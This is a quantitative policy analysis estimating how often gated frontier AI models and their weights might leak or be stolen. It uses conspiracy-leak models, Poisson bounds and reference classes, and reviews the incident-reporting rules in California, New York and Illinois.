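Another way to estimate the risk of a leak is to start from the number of people who have access. Suppose 5,000 people do, which would be 25 at each of the roughly 200 organisations that Bloomberg reported in June. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a leak in a year, and their chances are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 39%. If each person's chance is 1 in 100,000, it is about 5%.

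It would be very hard to tell which of those two figures is closer to the truth. An employer with 1,000 approved users would see, on average, one leak every ten years at the higher rate and one every hundred years at the lower rate.

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) estimates the yearly chance that any one person will give away a shared secret. Grimes wanted to know whether thousands of people could have kept a faked Moon landing secret. He took three real secrets that came out, assumed that each had at least an even chance of being exposed by the time it was, and worked backwards to the chance per person. The last column applies his figures to 5,000 approved users.

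| Secret | People involved, at most | Years until exposure | Yearly chance per person | Chance of a leak among 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The NSA's PRISM surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million | 2% |
| The Tuskegee syphilis experiment | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million | 2% |
| Flawed forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million | 71% |

The results range from negligible to very likely, and they depend heavily on the head counts. The 30,000 people in the PRISM row are the NSA's entire staff. If only a tenth of them knew about the programme, the 2% rises to about 18%. Grimes chose the largest plausible numbers to get the lowest reasonable estimate.

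Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn’t Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* objected that three cases don't make a pattern, that Grimes seems to have guessed the head counts, and that he had no data on secrets that were never exposed. It compared the last problem to the "toupee fallacy", the belief that all toupees look fake because you never notice the good ones. Grimes himself wrote that the details of a conspiracy are rarely known unless it fails. His large head counts lower his estimate of the leak rate per person and his use of exposed secrets raises it, and nobody can say which effect is bigger.

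The motives also differ. Edward Snowden, Peter Buxtun and Frederic Whitehurst exposed these three secrets because they objected to what their employers were doing. An approved user of Mythos is more likely to cause a leak through carelessness or for money, and whistleblowers' behaviour is a poor basis for predicting either.

### Shared employers and shared systems

These calculations treat each person as a separate risk. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later paper using the same kind of model, states this assumption explicitly. But colleagues share an IT department and often a login service, so one intruder may get everybody's access at once.

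Suppose the 5,000 users work for 200 employers, 25 at each, and each user's entire 1 in 10,000 annual risk comes from failures that expose everyone at one employer. The chance of at least one such failure in a year is then 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰, or about 2%, instead of the 39% the simple formula gives. Leaks would be rarer, but each would expose 25 people's access instead of one person's, so the expected number of exposed users would still be one every two years.

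A system that every user relies on adds a risk that doesn't depend on the number of users. If the provider's login system has a 5% chance of failing in a year, and each of 5,000 users has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a leak, the combined chance is about 10%. Removing half the users would lower it only to about 7%.

The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview in April seems to have been a failure of a shared system, the contractors' data-collection platform, so stricter customer vetting would not have prevented it.

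Attackers who find a way into one member's account will try it on the others, so leaks probably come in clusters. A period without leaks is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be if leaks were independent.

### One case in a year and a half

Anthropic's gated programme has run since April 2026 and OpenAI's since February, about 1.5 programme-years in total. One case of unauthorised access, in April, has been publicly confirmed. That gives a rate of 0.67 cases per programme-year, but with only one case, the true rate could be much higher or lower.

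If leaks happen at random at a steady rate, and *m* is the number to expect in the period, the chance of seeing none is e^(−*m*) and the chance of seeing exactly one is *m*e^(−*m*). The usual 95% range excludes values of *m* so low that even one case would be a surprise, and values so high that only one would be:

1 − e^(−*m*) = 0.025, so *m* = 0.025

e^(−*m*)(1 + *m*) = 0.025, so *m* = 5.57

Dividing both bounds by 1.5 gives a range of roughly 0.02 to 3.7 cases a year, or from one every 59 years to one every three months. If each case permanently ended a six-month head start, which the April case did not, the expected head start would be between 2.7 months and almost six months.

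No other candidate is strong enough to include in the count. The report that a China-linked group gained access to Mythos relies on one unnamed source. Zhipu's distillation attempt used a public model, and the criminals who tried to get a Claude model before its release failed. Counting the reported Mythos access as a second case would change the range to about 0.16 to 4.8 a year, which is hardly more informative.

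The number of people who could have caused a leak also rose and fell several times during the 1.5 programme-years. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after the US government's June order, some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial-security firm Dragos, kept Mythos Preview, while the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA lost its access. Anthropic then restored access for selected organisations, according to *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (Moon, 2026).

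Counting only customers makes the record look better but not much more precise. No leak from an approved Mythos customer is publicly known, over roughly 100 organisation-years if membership has stayed near 200 since June. When there are no cases in *T* organisation-years, the 95% upper limit on the annual rate is about 3/*T*, because if three cases were expected, there would be none only 5% of the time. The limit here is about 3% a year for each organisation, so there could still be as many as six leaks a year across 200 organisations.

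The same rule applies to theft of weights. If three leading developers had each gone five years without a publicly known theft, the upper limit would be 3/15, or 0.2 publicly known thefts a year for each company. If one theft in four became public, the limit on all thefts would be 0.8 a year for each company.

More months without a leak will improve estimates of the risk, but slowly. Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly risk of a leak per user is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. With 5,000 independent users, a year without a leak would happen 61% of the time at the higher risk and 95% of the time at the lower one. After such a year, the forecaster should lower the probability of the higher risk from 50% to 0.61/(0.61 + 0.95), or 39%.

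### Hacking tool, cloud service or trade secret

With so little direct evidence, forecasters have to estimate the chance that a gated model will leak from how often leaks happened in a group of similar cases, called a reference class. But a gated model belongs to several reference classes, and they lead to different forecasts.

Hacking tools are an obvious comparison for gated AI models because the same people want both. Criminals and spies bought, cracked and stole Cobalt Strike for the same reason they would want Mythos, and Cobalt Strike's maker also relied on vetting. But the commercial testing tools that leaked were all files that customers installed. Applying their leak rate to a hosted model assumes that attackers' interest matters more than how the product reaches its users.

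Nighthawk may eventually provide some evidence on whether keeping control on the maker's side makes a real difference. After the leak, MDSec stopped releasing new versions until it had rebuilt the licensing. Since July 2025, Nighthawk's server will not start until it has contacted MDSec, which can refuse, and the downloaded files are useless before that. MDSec does not call the new system uncrackable. If it goes uncracked for several years, that would suggest that this kind of control helps, though Nighthawk is only one tool.

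Cloud services, like gated models, run on the provider's machines and require users to log in. Thieves mostly take accounts from these services. Somebody who steals an email account can read the messages but can't set up a copy of the email service. If gated models follow the same pattern, stolen logins will be common and a working copy of the model will almost never leak.

The weakness of the comparison is that few thieves would want a copy of an email service, which is worth little without its users and their data, whereas a model's weights are useful by themselves. If people rarely steal the software behind cloud services, that may be because they have little reason to, so the rarity of theft is weaker evidence that the software is hard to steal.

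Trade secrets are closer to weights in this respect. They are expensive to develop and easy to copy, and foreign competitors want them, as Linwei Ding's case at Google shows. But a thief usually needs a factory and experienced staff to get any value from a stolen design, and only suitable servers to use stolen weights. Weights are therefore more tempting to steal, though they are also harder to take because the files are large and few people have access to them. Thefts of trade secrets are also hard to count, because companies have reasons not to announce them.

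It makes more sense to choose a comparison class for each thing that could leak than to choose one for the whole product. Logins to gated models leak in the same ways as other cloud logins. Exploits that a model writes are ordinary hacking tools. No class fits model weights well, so a precise forecast of their theft mostly reflects the forecaster's choice of comparison.

### What the state laws will bring to light

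Better reporting would narrow these ranges. Each provider would need to publish how many organisations and people have access, how many cases of unauthorised use it found, how long each case lasted, who noticed it and whether it involved model weights. Providers with no cases would need to report that too, because the current record omits years without cases. If ten programmes reported 20 cases between them over three years, the estimate would still be 0.67 cases per programme per year, but the 95% range would shrink to between 0.4 and 1.0.

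The new laws in California, New York and Illinois will supply little of this. All three require developers of "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to report any "critical safety incident". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts unauthorised access to a model's weights, or copying of them, only if it "results in death or bodily injury". *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes the same condition in New York's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also includes it. If someone copied the weights of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic would therefore not have to report the theft under this heading unless it led to death or injury.

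The definition also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which includes cyberattacks that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, but only if the model carries out the attack without meaningful human oversight. NotPetya exceeded the damage threshold, but an attack of that size might not qualify if human operators used a stolen model to write their exploits and ran the operation themselves.

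An earlier version of New York's bill, which the legislature passed in June 2025, went much further. It covered theft of model weights, unauthorised access to them, and unauthorised use of a model, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. An incident had to provide evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but it didn't have to have hurt anyone.

| Event | Reportable under the three laws | Reportable under New York's 2025 bill |
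|---|---|---|
| An outsider uses a gated model through a stolen login | No | If it showed an increased risk of critical harm |
| A state copies the weights and uses them quietly | No, unless somebody is killed or injured | If it showed an increased risk of critical harm |
| Criminals use stolen weights against a hospital and a patient dies | Yes, if the developer learns of it | Yes |

Where the laws apply, New York and Illinois require developers to report incidents sooner than California does. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) contrasts New York's 72 hours with California's 15 days. The reporting period starts only when a developer discovers the incident or has good reason to believe it happened, so a theft that nobody notices is never counted. Members of the public can also send reports, which could help because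 outsiders have often been first to notice a leak.

The incident reports will contain little that a forecaster could use. According to IRMI, New York's reporting form must cover the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. None of these items would show how long the incident went unnoticed or how many people had access. California and Illinois also exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. California's emergency-services office will publish an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information, according to Mayer Brown (2025), and Illinois must publish its first by January 2029. If either report showed no incidents for a year, any number of thefts could still have gone unreported.

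Illinois may reveal more because it requires audits, which the other two states do not, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it follows its own published safety rules, including those for protecting unreleased weights. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the findings within 30 days. These audits could show that a company's controls are weak, but auditors don't have to count leaks.

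An employee might also expose a theft that a company had kept quiet. California protects safety staff who tell the state's attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, and Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. New York's law does not protect whistleblowers.
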